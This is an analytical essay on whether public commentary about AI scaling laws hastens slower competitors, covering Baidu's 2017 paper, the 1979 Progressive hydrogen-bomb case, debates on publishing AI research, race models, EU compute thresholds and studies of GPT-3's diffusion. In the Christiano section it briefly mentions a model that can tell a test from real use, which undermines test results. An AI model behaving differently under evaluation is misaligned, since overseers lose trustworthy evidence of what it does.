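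A newsletter could fix the first problem by reminding people that the paper exists. The second is harder, since a reader who thinks algorithms matter most can study Baidu's curves and still see only a guide to collecting data. Gwern was also answering a question about people who wrote popular books on AI around 2020, so the neglect he describes was partly by other commentators. He also makes the paper sound more decisive than it was. He says it showed scaling laws that continue practically forever, but Hestness and colleagues expected the error to level off eventually. They also saw their largest runs drift above the trend, though more careful tuning brought some of them back.

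Outside commentary on the paper did exist. Nathan Benaich, an investor, highlighted it in his summary of AI news for the first quarter of 2018. The blog The Morning Paper then covered it in a post with the same title as the paper, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), which praised it as a "wonderful study" that could affect the strategies of some companies. The blogger had in mind that a company should find a promising model on a small dataset before scaling up, and could use the curve to predict the return on collecting more data. One sentence originally promised an "exponential path of improvement". A reader objected that a power law is nothing of the kind, and the blogger corrected it. (An executive who saw only the first version would have come away with a far rosier idea of the returns.)

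The paper also reached business readers by other routes. An investment website republished Baidu Research's own summary. Aidoc, which makes AI for reading medical scans, cited The Morning Paper's coverage on its blog and recommended using a small amount of data to estimate how much more data would help. So outsiders had selected the paper and explained it in plainer terms, and at least one company had drawn advice on managing data from it.

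Better commentary in 2018 would have had to recommend spending on the least promising row of the table. The main reason to do so came later, when GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and then GPT-3 showed that a model trained only to predict text picks up other skills. A commentator could have guessed this in 2018 but would have had few results to connect. An outsider also couldn't have made the paper better known inside Baidu, where it was written. Yet OpenAI trained GPT-3, so a lack of summaries doesn't explain why Baidu's managers didn't do it first.

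Dario Amodei, whose group at OpenAI later measured scaling trends for language models, was the first author of an earlier Baidu paper on speech recognition, which Hestness and colleagues cite for showing power-law gains from more data. One of the people who did most to act on scaling curves had therefore plotted some himself and didn't need outside commentary to find them.

Baidu's paper is good evidence that publication alone isn't enough for adoption, but much weaker evidence that commentary could have brought it about. Commentators after GPT-3 were better placed to speed adoption because they had far more results to draw together.

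### The hydrogen bomb article

The US government once argued in court that a collection of public facts can be too dangerous to print. In 1979 it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, said he had used only unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren wrote that the government claimed the right to censor even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", that information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country.

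Warren granted a preliminary injunction. Part of his reasoning shows what a skilled compiler contributes. Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant and ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, something very few of its readers could have done.

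Warren also described French physicists of the late 1930s whose equation for a chain reaction did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions. The idea seems elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year. Experts can evidently know all the relevant facts and still fail to connect them.

He didn't think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, by giving it a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He answered the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that time itself can be very important. He was treating the harm as an acceleration, which is also what the formula for competitor-months measures.

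The injunction didn't protect the secret for long. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in an encyclopedia of First Amendment law, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper printed. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether the government may suppress a compilation. The lawsuit probably drew more attention to the secret than the magazine, with a circulation of about 40,000, could have drawn alone.

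Morland's article differs from an essay on scaling in two ways. It wasn't purely a compilation, because Warren found concepts in it that he couldn't find in public, and the physicist Hans Bethe said the same in an affidavit. Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to disclose data on nuclear weapons when they have reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign country. An essay on published scaling curves breaks no such law.

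A deeper difference is that Warren had in mind a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb but didn't know how to build one, while a slower competitor in AI can look up how to train a large model but hasn't decided that it wants to. Helping a country avoid blind alleys is a way of informing it. The case therefore supports the claim that a compilation can inform people who already had access to every part of it, but it isn't evidence that a compilation can persuade people who doubt that the project is worthwhile.

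### Drawing attention to what is public

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, made an argument in 2025 that does concern persuasion. His target was the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, whose authors included four of the people who went on to found Anthropic. Ellen said that the paper was no information hazard. His complaint was that it drew attention to scaling, including the attention of competitors, which he called reckless for people who wanted more time to work on safety. He granted that the result was scientifically interesting, but so was speeding up fission. (Ellen acknowledged that he wasn't offering a balanced analysis, and most of his criticism concerns what this group built rather than what it published.)

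(Bostrom would still call this an information hazard, namely an attention hazard. Ellen seems to mean only that the paper revealed no dangerous secret.)

His reasoning also applies to commentators. If the formulas caused the harm, Kaplan and colleagues did it in January 2020, and repeating the formulas to people who already had them would add nothing. But if attention caused it, anyone who draws more attention to scaling adds to the harm, even without discovering anything. The amounts may be very different, since Kaplan and colleagues had OpenAI's name on their paper and a much larger model on the way, and a typical blogger has neither. Someone who blames attention can therefore fault Kaplan and colleagues and still consider the blogger harmless. But she can't argue that the blogger is harmless because the facts were already public, since she doesn't think the facts caused the harm.

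Ellen's comparison of two papers suggests that commentators might avoid most of the harm by writing about scaling as a danger. To him, the opening of the GPT-3 paper reads like the start of a recipe for improving capabilities. In the other paper, from 2021, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others ask how big a language model is too big and concentrate on the risks. He guesses that careful safety researchers write more like that.

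Tamsin Leake, head of research at Orthogonal, a group that works on the theory of AI agents, rejects this defence. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Leake argued that a writer who labels an idea as powerful and frightening still shows people which ideas are powerful.

Leake takes the strictest position in this dispute. She thinks that basically any idea about AI might do harm if it spreads, and that AI safety researchers should share theirs only in private, with colleagues they trust. Far more people, with far more money, are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, so she expects most published ideas to help the first group more. To the defence that something is already out there, she answers that this is a matter of degree, and that if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should bring that up to 87%. She also doesn't accept a small effect as an excuse,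 since it is still a push in the wrong direction.

Leake has also applied this to telling people that AI is powerful, which is close to what an essay on the scaling hypothesis does. Some companies and states will respond by building it, and others will take fright. She thinks, without being sure, that the damage from the first response outweighs the benefit of the second. One sufficiently capable builder could cause a catastrophe, while those who take fright would have to stop every builder. (In replying to critics she was less absolute. She approved of most research into which goals an AI should have, and said that she wanted people to weigh the decision to publish, because some weren't weighing it enough.)

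A commenter called leogao replied that people who worry about this overrate their own ideas. Leogao argued that ideas that help much are hard to find, and that it is very hard to convince anyone of them without a reputation for being right, because everyone is busy promoting their own agenda. On this view, ideas are easy to produce, but knowing which ones are correct is valuable. Researchers learn that from strong experimental evidence or from the endorsement of someone they highly respect.

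If ideas are plentiful and reliable judgements about them are scarce, a competitor may gain more from a respected outsider selecting the right idea and vouching for it than from the idea itself. The same argument is a good defence of the ordinary blogger, whose endorsement is worth little.

Another commenter assumed that at least ten people work on making AI more capable for each person who works on safety. On that assumption, capabilities research would speed up by at most 10% if every safety researcher switched sides, while safety research would slow down by 50% if they all stopped publishing and became half as productive as a result. Leake objected that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, and gave the example of training models on human feedback, which helped OpenAI turn its text predictors into a useful product. The commenter doubted that this was typical.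 In any case, the arithmetic only counts people's own research, so it leaves out the effect of someone who persuades a company to hire 500 engineers, which adds much more to capabilities than her own labour.

### The calculation with persuasion included

The earlier estimate of 0.06 competitor-months, for an essay that appears after the labs have published, gave it a 2% chance of being the deciding source and a 10% chance of then changing the decision. Someone who takes synthesis and endorsement seriously might raise the first chance to 20% and the second to 30%, and leave the other figures alone:

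$$5 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 \times 6 = 1.8$$

That is thirty times the earlier figure and twice the 0.9 competitor-months for an essay written before the labs published. The two sides disagree about how large the persuasive effect is, though they can agree on what the labs made public.

Very few essays can have a 20% chance of being decisive, though. If only one source can be decisive at a given company, the sources' chances can't add up to more than 100%. Five essays at 20% each would leave nothing for the labs' papers, rival products or the company's own engineers. Among fifty equally influential writers, each has at most a 2% chance. Even with a 30% chance of changing the decision, that comes to 0.18 competitor-months per writer, or nine for all fifty. A figure of 1.8 might be right for one famous essay, or for a report that officials treat as authoritative, but is far too high for an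 ordinary contribution.

### Results and essays

Defenders of outside discussion can also reply that results move doubters more often than essays do, and Gwern's own history supports this. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in the mid-2000s he read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that enough computing power would bring about AI, and thought it was magical thinking. He closely followed the updated forecasts that Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, published on his blog, but remained sceptical. He began to waver when AlexNet succeeded in 2012, and more so as he watched models and datasets grow year after year. GPT-2 shook him, and he calls GPT-3 the crucial test, because if scaling didn't work, a model so much larger than its predecessor should have been unimpressive.

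If years of argument from capable writers couldn't convince someone who read them with interest, one essay is unlikely to convince a sceptical finance director. (This is one person's recollection, and he may have tidied it up.)

The same recollection shows that results don't always persuade people either. When the GPT-3 paper appeared, Gwern saw people on Twitter treating it as proof that scaling worked badly, since the model wasn't even state of the art. This made him angry enough to write his essay. A decade of reading had prepared him to interpret such a result, but the people he was arguing with had apparently drawn the opposite conclusion from it. An essay is probably most likely to change a decision in the months after a result like that, while people who have all seen the numbers still disagree about what they mean.

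## The case that open discussion is worth some acceleration

An essay about AI scaling may alert regulators as well as excite investors, so someone can accept that outside writers bring competitors into the field sooner and still want them to write.

Paul Christiano makes the fullest version of this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He posted it in July 2023 at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He discusses the abilities and limits of existing models, especially *language-model agents*, programs that use a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out. He wanted the team to share test tasks, results and descriptions of what agents did well or badly, even if some details helped people build slightly better agents.

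Applying his argument to essays on the scaling hypothesis extends it beyond what he discussed, but the extension is fairly natural because he also wanted people to understand how AI's capabilities are "likely to change over time". He described the post as an outline of his view rather than a complete or convincing case for it.

### A day now for half a day later

Christiano thinks that speeding up AI now may slow it down later, because early investment uses up the easy improvements. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy ways to improve agents would accumulate, and agents would improve suddenly once companies invested more. Investing earlier would use up those improvements while the underlying models were still weak.

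He guesses that speeding up AI by one day today, through better agents, slows later progress by half a day, though he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guesses that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because by then researchers will be able to study dangerous behaviour in systems much closer to the ones they worry about, and governments will have more reason to act.

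Let $r$ be the share of a day that comes back, and $v$ the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net value of a one-day speed-up, measured in present days, is

$$rv - 1$$

With Christiano's guesses this is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 = 0$. Powerful AI arrives half a day sooner, but the half-day regained is worth as much as the day lost. Other guesses give very different answers:

| Share of the day that comes back | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
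| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The last row is possible because of a point in one of his footnotes. Speeding up every kind of progress by one day must bring the outcome forward by exactly one day, so $r$ has to average zero across all of them. He thinks it is positive for software and for investment specific to AI, but well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. A negative $r$ means that a day gained now leads to further gains later. (The figure of −0.5 is only illustrative.)

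This is a problem for anyone who uses the half-day estimate to defend scaling commentary, which mostly encourages people to buy compute. If labs buy up existing chips, Christiano expects an immediate boost and then slower growth, because the next boost has to wait for the chipmaker TSMC to produce more, and the one after that for new factories. But if an essay helps persuade someone to pay for the factories, its effect belongs in the bottom row.

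### Who learns from public information

Christiano has other reasons to think the acceleration is small. Many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could, and were running short of chips, money and trained scientists. Making more people enthusiastic would therefore add less than it once did. Many things affect the pace of progress, and he complains that if every alarming claim about acceleration were true, together they would explain far more than 100% of the variation. (The shares of influence claimed for individual essays have the same problem.)

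He also argues that public information mostly reaches people outside the field. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so a written account is most useful to everyone else. He thinks clarity and consensus affect policy at governments and labs more than they affect investment.

Christiano describes several ways that a better understanding of AI capabilities could reduce risk. A lab that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough against theft. Even a careful lab could wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and then trust the test results. Reckless policies are also harder to defend when many people understand what the systems can do. Christiano thinks that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are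 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, though he calls this ratio a "wild guess".

A ratio of 5 would leave the case for openness considerable room for error. A scaling essay would do more harm than good only if it provided less than a fifth as much benefit per unit of acceleration as a test result does. That could easily happen, though. A regulator learns from a test result what a particular model can do. From an essay on the scaling hypothesis, she learns that something more powerful is probably coming, but a finance director can learn from the same essay that he could build it.

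Christiano's point about outsiders is also less reassuring here than in its original setting. The people outside the field include the executives and ministers of slower competitors, whom an essay might bring into the race. A government can be both a regulator and a competitor, so the same briefing may lead it to draft a law and to fund a national model.

### Replies to Christiano

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that agents would remain as safe as Christiano described. Christiano likes agents because they work through steps that people can follow. Habryka expected developers to train them end to end, rewarding the whole system for completing complicated tasks and letting it find its own methods. He ranked this among the worst ways to develop AI if people want it to stay aligned with their intentions. Christiano replied that models were doing much better when they reasoned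 in writing, roughly as people do, and offered to bet that the gap would widen. Both have turned out partly right, since labs now use a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to produce models that write out long chains of reasoning.

Habryka still guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another commenter explained that someone could hold both views because the case for better understanding doesn't depend on the case for faster agents. Christiano agreed that either case would be enough. But he thinks that, at any given level of ability, relying on agents is safer than relying on larger models, so an essay that promotes larger models encourages the approach he considers less safe. A defender of scaling commentary can therefore use only the case for better understanding.

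Other commenters questioned the trade of a day for half a day. One pointed out that people who practise building agents now will be better at it when stronger models arrive, which would make $r$ smaller. Another noticed that the trade assumes the next big jump in capabilities won't itself be catastrophic, since if it is, the extra time later may never come.

Another worry was that labs would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities. The commenter who raised it suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A member of the testing team replied that the team's report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task. Writers on scaling could similarly publish the overall trend without ranking the companies.

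The most damaging objection to the case for these benefits came from a critic who thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do if they discovered dangerous capabilities. He wanted people to start working on hard limits immediately. If he is right, a later day may be worth no more than a day now, because nobody would know how to use it. Christiano would presumably reply that plans improve as the danger becomes concrete. In another footnote, he says that policy research had already increased and improved as AI became more capable.

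### Has early spending slowed later growth?

To illustrate the effect of early investment, Christiano imagines that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thinks this would have reduced the risk, because spending could not then have grown much further and later progress would have needed a lot of labour. By 2023, however, he thought further acceleration was harmful on balance, partly because the world was on track to scale up by another five orders of magnitude "distressingly quickly".

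Spending has so far given his view little support. The investment of 2023 had not slowed later growth by 2026, when the four largest spenders still planned a 77% rise.

But this is a weak test, because nobody knows how fast spending would have grown if companies had started later. The slowdown may also still be ahead. At 77% a year, spending grows tenfold in about four years, which would take those four companies to around $7 trillion in 2030, more than Germany's annual output. They can't keep that up for long, and early spending brings the limit closer. But it also pays for chip factories and for products that earn revenue, and both raise the limit. Christiano knew that some people expected this kind of momentum. He wrote that the previous ten years of AI pointed strongly the other way, but he didn't set out the analysis.

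### When rivals know each other's strength

A formal model gives some support to openness on different grounds. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) asked whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability $x$, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance, so a state's performance is $k = x - s$. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

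Winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins and avoids a disaster, the loser gets $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the *enmity* between the two. State 1 wins with probability

$$P(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

The number $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how reliably the state with the better performance wins. When $m$ is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 65% when $m$ is 6, and 99% when $m$ is 50.

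Making capabilities public gives states less reason to cut corners on safety if they turn out to be far apart, since doing so is unlikely to change who wins. If they turn out to be close, they have more reason, because a small cut in safety might win the race. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states that take risks in case they are behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is the more dangerous arrangement only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at $m = 6$. Below that, luck matters enough that even closely matched rivals gain too little from cutting corners. (States that don't know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own, but Emery-Xu and colleagues consider such complete ignorance unrealistic.)

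They illustrate the two dangers with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. With Sputnik, the first satellite, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch showed the Americans that the Soviets were further along than they had thought, and the United States revived its delayed programme and reached orbit four months later.

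The model leaves out the main harm that critics of scaling commentary worry about, which is drawing new competitors into the race. Both states are racing from the start, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so publishing can't bring in a third. The information in the model is also about the rivals' capabilities, while a scaling essay is mostly about how AI improves with more spending.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of states that deploy risky technology, bears more directly on slower competitors. It concludes that a laggard that isn't very capable uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader, so commentary that helps laggards catch up could remove a reason for restraint.

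Scaling commentary may also change how decisive people think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with clarity about how research effort turns into success, and a writer who argues that more compute reliably increases capability is claiming to have that clarity. If rivals believe the claim, they may behave as though decisiveness, $m$, were high, which is when openness is most dangerous. Being able to predict an AI system's loss doesn't guarantee being able to predict who will win the race, since rivals can still differ in data, talent and luck, but a minister may not draw that distinction. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cautioned readers against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

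### Compute thresholds in law

The benefits of open discussion are easier to check in legislation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can use the $6ND$ rule to predict whether a model will cross the line. For 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is

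$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

That is just over the threshold and about 38 times the compute used for GPT-3. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, so a regulator can ask for early warning. Early warning is harder to arrange under a rule based on what the finished model can do.

Outsiders did not make such a rule possible on their own. OpenAI published its compute estimates in 2018, and the $6ND$ formula comes from the labs' own papers. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models because products such as ChatGPT appeared while they were still working on the Act. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* credits both scholars and AI labs with supporting thresholds. The United States was the first government to adopt one, in an October 2023 executive order that set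 a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump later revoked the order.

Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, also explained publicly what the thresholds meant in money. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations then takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $6.9 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $10.4 million. The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations came to $104 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

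Outsiders had a clearer part in putting the law into practice. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission cites Epoch for its estimate that reaching the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission's Joint Research Centre also published an outside study of the threshold, co-written by Jaime Sevilla, who had defended Epoch's openness in 2022. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to a training run, before training begins, and that officials review the threshold regularly. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected this and other external studies to inform policy under the Act.

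Outsiders gave officials a source of figures other than the companies being regulated, though none of this shows that they caused the EU to adopt a threshold or to choose 10<sup>25</sup>. This benefit came from counting compute and estimating costs, not from arguing that scale will lead to very general capabilities, and a regulator can use Epoch's figures without believing the scaling hypothesis.

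The threshold may also be a poor way to find dangerous models. CERRE questions whether training compute is either sufficient or necessary for estimating a model's risk. An earlier analysis, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures. Thresholds need updating because training compute for leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so the frontier moves from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a year and a half.

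Officials have been slow to act on this. Clark had warned about the number of companies in March 2024, and Erben and colleagues had proposed regular reviews by October 2025. Yet in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Two years of public warnings had not been enough in this case, though Christiano may be right that policy responds to shared understanding.

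## Did the labs' own papers convince slower competitors?

Companies can be as slow as officials to act on published evidence. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper that May. Outside commentators had nobody left to persuade if these papers convinced every company that could afford a large model, but if most executives ignored the papers, commentators could still persuade them until something else did.

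Ben Cottier investigated GPT-3's effects in detail in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts for Rethink Priorities. "Diffusion" is the spread of a technique, or of the ability to use it, from its first developer to others. He finished the series at the end of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have had much effect on what he was studying.

Cottier wrote case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used its whole network for every token and its developer had used at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train it to predict text, about a third of the number used to train GPT-3. Two of the nine didn't meet this definition, but he found them interesting for other reasons. He spent about 500 hours on the project and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

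### How early was GPT-3?

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just before its release, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He got this by averaging three estimates of when a model like it was due.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3's publication | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
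| The same trend, adjusted for unusually large models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher at an AI safety lab | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The adjustment in the middle row reflects the fact that many language models had used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted for their date. Cottier therefore looked up when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The weighted average is

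$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 10.9$$

These inputs are weak. They disagree so much that two of the three, 2 months and 25 months, lie outside the interval Cottier gives for their average. The two trend estimates use the same data, and he says his interval ignores this and should probably be wider. The researcher said GPT-3 probably pushed other labs towards large language models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have gone. Cottier had to reinterpret this guess about GPT-3's effect as a guess about when people expected such a model.

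Cottier thinks GPT-3 came early mostly because OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute than its rivals, especially Google. An early model doesn't necessarily speed up other labs, and he estimated that effect separately. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

(He gives the same figures, six months and 1 to 18, for how long it would have taken somebody else to discover either the scaling laws or a model as capable as GPT-3 if OpenAI had published neither paper. The two estimates are easy to confuse, but this one is about when a rival would have made the discovery independently.)

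Cottier couldn't tell whether the six-month speed-up at Google and DeepMind came from insiders who knew about GPT-3 before its publication, from the paper, or from the publicity that followed. The paper could account for all of the speed-up, some of it, or none.

Even so, the estimate gives a sense of scale for the earlier calculations. Six months at each of two labs is 12 competitor-months. The highest figure in those calculations, for a very influential essay, was 1.8 competitor-months, or 15% of GPT-3's entire effect on the two labs. That seems like a lot for an essay. The lowest figure for an essay after publication, 0.01, is less than a thousandth of it. (The comparison is rough, since Google and DeepMind had the same parent company and both were already training language models.)

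### The excitement came after the paper

The GPT-3 paper did not attract much attention when it came out. According to Cottier, the big surge of excitement came after OpenAI gave selected people online access to the model and they posted demonstrations on Twitter.

An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back, partly out of concern about speeding up AI, though the employee thought a delay of months didn't really count. Cottier puts the delay at about four months. OpenAI also wrote the paper in a way meant to avoid hype, including a discussion of the model's weaknesses. If Cottier is right about the excitement, OpenAI undid the effect of the delay and the careful wording by letting people try the model.

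Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that did most to speed up similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. The people posting demonstrations were largely outsiders, which counts against the view that outsiders add nothing. But they were showing what the model could do, which is different from writing about scaling. A sceptic who watches GPT-3 write a working program has seen some evidence for herself, but to be convinced by an essay about scaling curves she has to trust the essayist's judgement about what the curves mean. Cottier is very unsure whether the publicity changed what any particular leading lab decided to do.

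### Money, skill and belief

For most organisations, disbelief wasn't the main obstacle. Cottier found that the cost of compute did most to hold back the development of models like GPT-3, followed by the difficulty of finding people who knew how to train them. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on compute for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. (His 90% interval for the larger figure runs from $15 million to $130 million.)

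By 2022, an organisation with about $10 million for compute needed only around four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models. An organisation with $2 million could afford very few mistakes, so it would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven labs.

EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, shows how far a group that believed in scaling could get without money. It set out to copy GPT-3, and the cloud company CoreWeave gave it free computing power because it wanted someone to test its new hardware. The resulting model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, told Cottier that the group could probably have matched GPT-3's size with more chips. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, Black put the chance at 40–50%.

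EleutherAI was already convinced about scaling, but it still benefited from OpenAI's paper because it copied many of GPT-3's training settings instead of searching for its own. Cottier puts the time saved at about a month in his summary, but at two weeks in his more detailed account.

Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the gains from scale were so predictable. This is good evidence for people who worry about persuasion, but the two labs got that insight from GPT-3, or had already started to reach it.

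### Google and DeepMind

DeepMind finished training Gopher, which performed better than GPT-3, in December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The project had started before the paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted the models for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. He said GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

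Irving didn't make clear whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, from the paper or from the publicity. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in the same month that Irving changed jobs. Some of OpenAI's confidence in scale may therefore have reached DeepMind through new employees before the GPT-3 paper came out, and essays could hardly have been as persuasive.

However, critics of scaling commentary have roughly this kind of organisational push in mind. DeepMind's researchers were already at work, and a rival's success apparently helped them get more support. At a company where researchers believe in scale but managers are hesitating, an outsider could conceivably have a similar but weaker effect.

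DeepMind didn't publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, a year after it had trained the model. Anyone listing the unconvinced companies during 2021 might well have included DeepMind by mistake. This makes it harder to estimate the harm of an essay, because there may be fewer slower competitors than it seems from outside.

Google was also closer to GPT-3 than its reputation for slowness suggests. Its chatbot Meena came out in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and took about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, more than a third of GPT-3's total. In 2022 Google announced two more large language models, LaMDA in January and PaLM in April, but released neither.

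Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason for holding models back. She said her managers genuinely worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands, and that Google was sceptical of using such models even in its internal products. Google trained PaLM, so it didn't need outside essays to learn that scale works. It was hesitating over whether to release the models to the public, and writing about power laws didn't address that question.

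### Meta's copy

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, and its accuracy on 14 tests was about 2% lower on average than GPT-3's. Hundreds or thousands of researchers could download it with Meta's approval.

Money doesn't explain the 23 months, because Meta could have afforded a copy of GPT-3 much sooner, even at OpenAI's price. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on compute in total, an eighth of what OpenAI had spent, partly because Nvidia's chips had improved. The core team had 11 people, and their logbook covers about 11 weeks.

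The OPT paper says the project was needed because restricted access to large language models had limited researchers' ability to study how the models worked and to deal with problems such as bias and toxic language. That reason has little to do with overtaking OpenAI. The French research agencies CNRS and GENCI had a similar motive when they provided €3 million in support for BLOOM, an open model by the BigScience collaboration. Both projects were responding more to OpenAI's secrecy about its model than to its published results.

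*Just Pivot to AI*, the 2023 forum post, said it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's AI researchers that scaling could lead beyond human intelligence. Six months before ChatGPT, some of those researchers had trained OPT, a model as large as GPT-3, so Meta had not ignored GPT-3. The post's claim could still be true, because people can copy a model to study it while doubting that larger ones will ever surpass humans, and Meta can spend $6 million on research without changing its strategy.

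### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft's decisions are much easier to follow, because two lawsuits made its executives' emails public. One was the US government's antitrust case against Google. The other was Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which produced a large batch of documents in 2026. The technology news site GeekWire went through more than 200 of them. (Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his claims, so they are only part of the story.)

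The main events were these:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| August 2017 | Microsoft balks at a large computing deal with OpenAI |
| January 2018 | Microsoft executives doubt that OpenAI's research is useful to them |
| October 2018 | Google publishes its paper on the language model BERT |
| June 2019 | Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, makes the case for investing |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
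| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes the scaling laws |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests a further $10 billion |

In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and called it a non-starter, so OpenAI went to Google.

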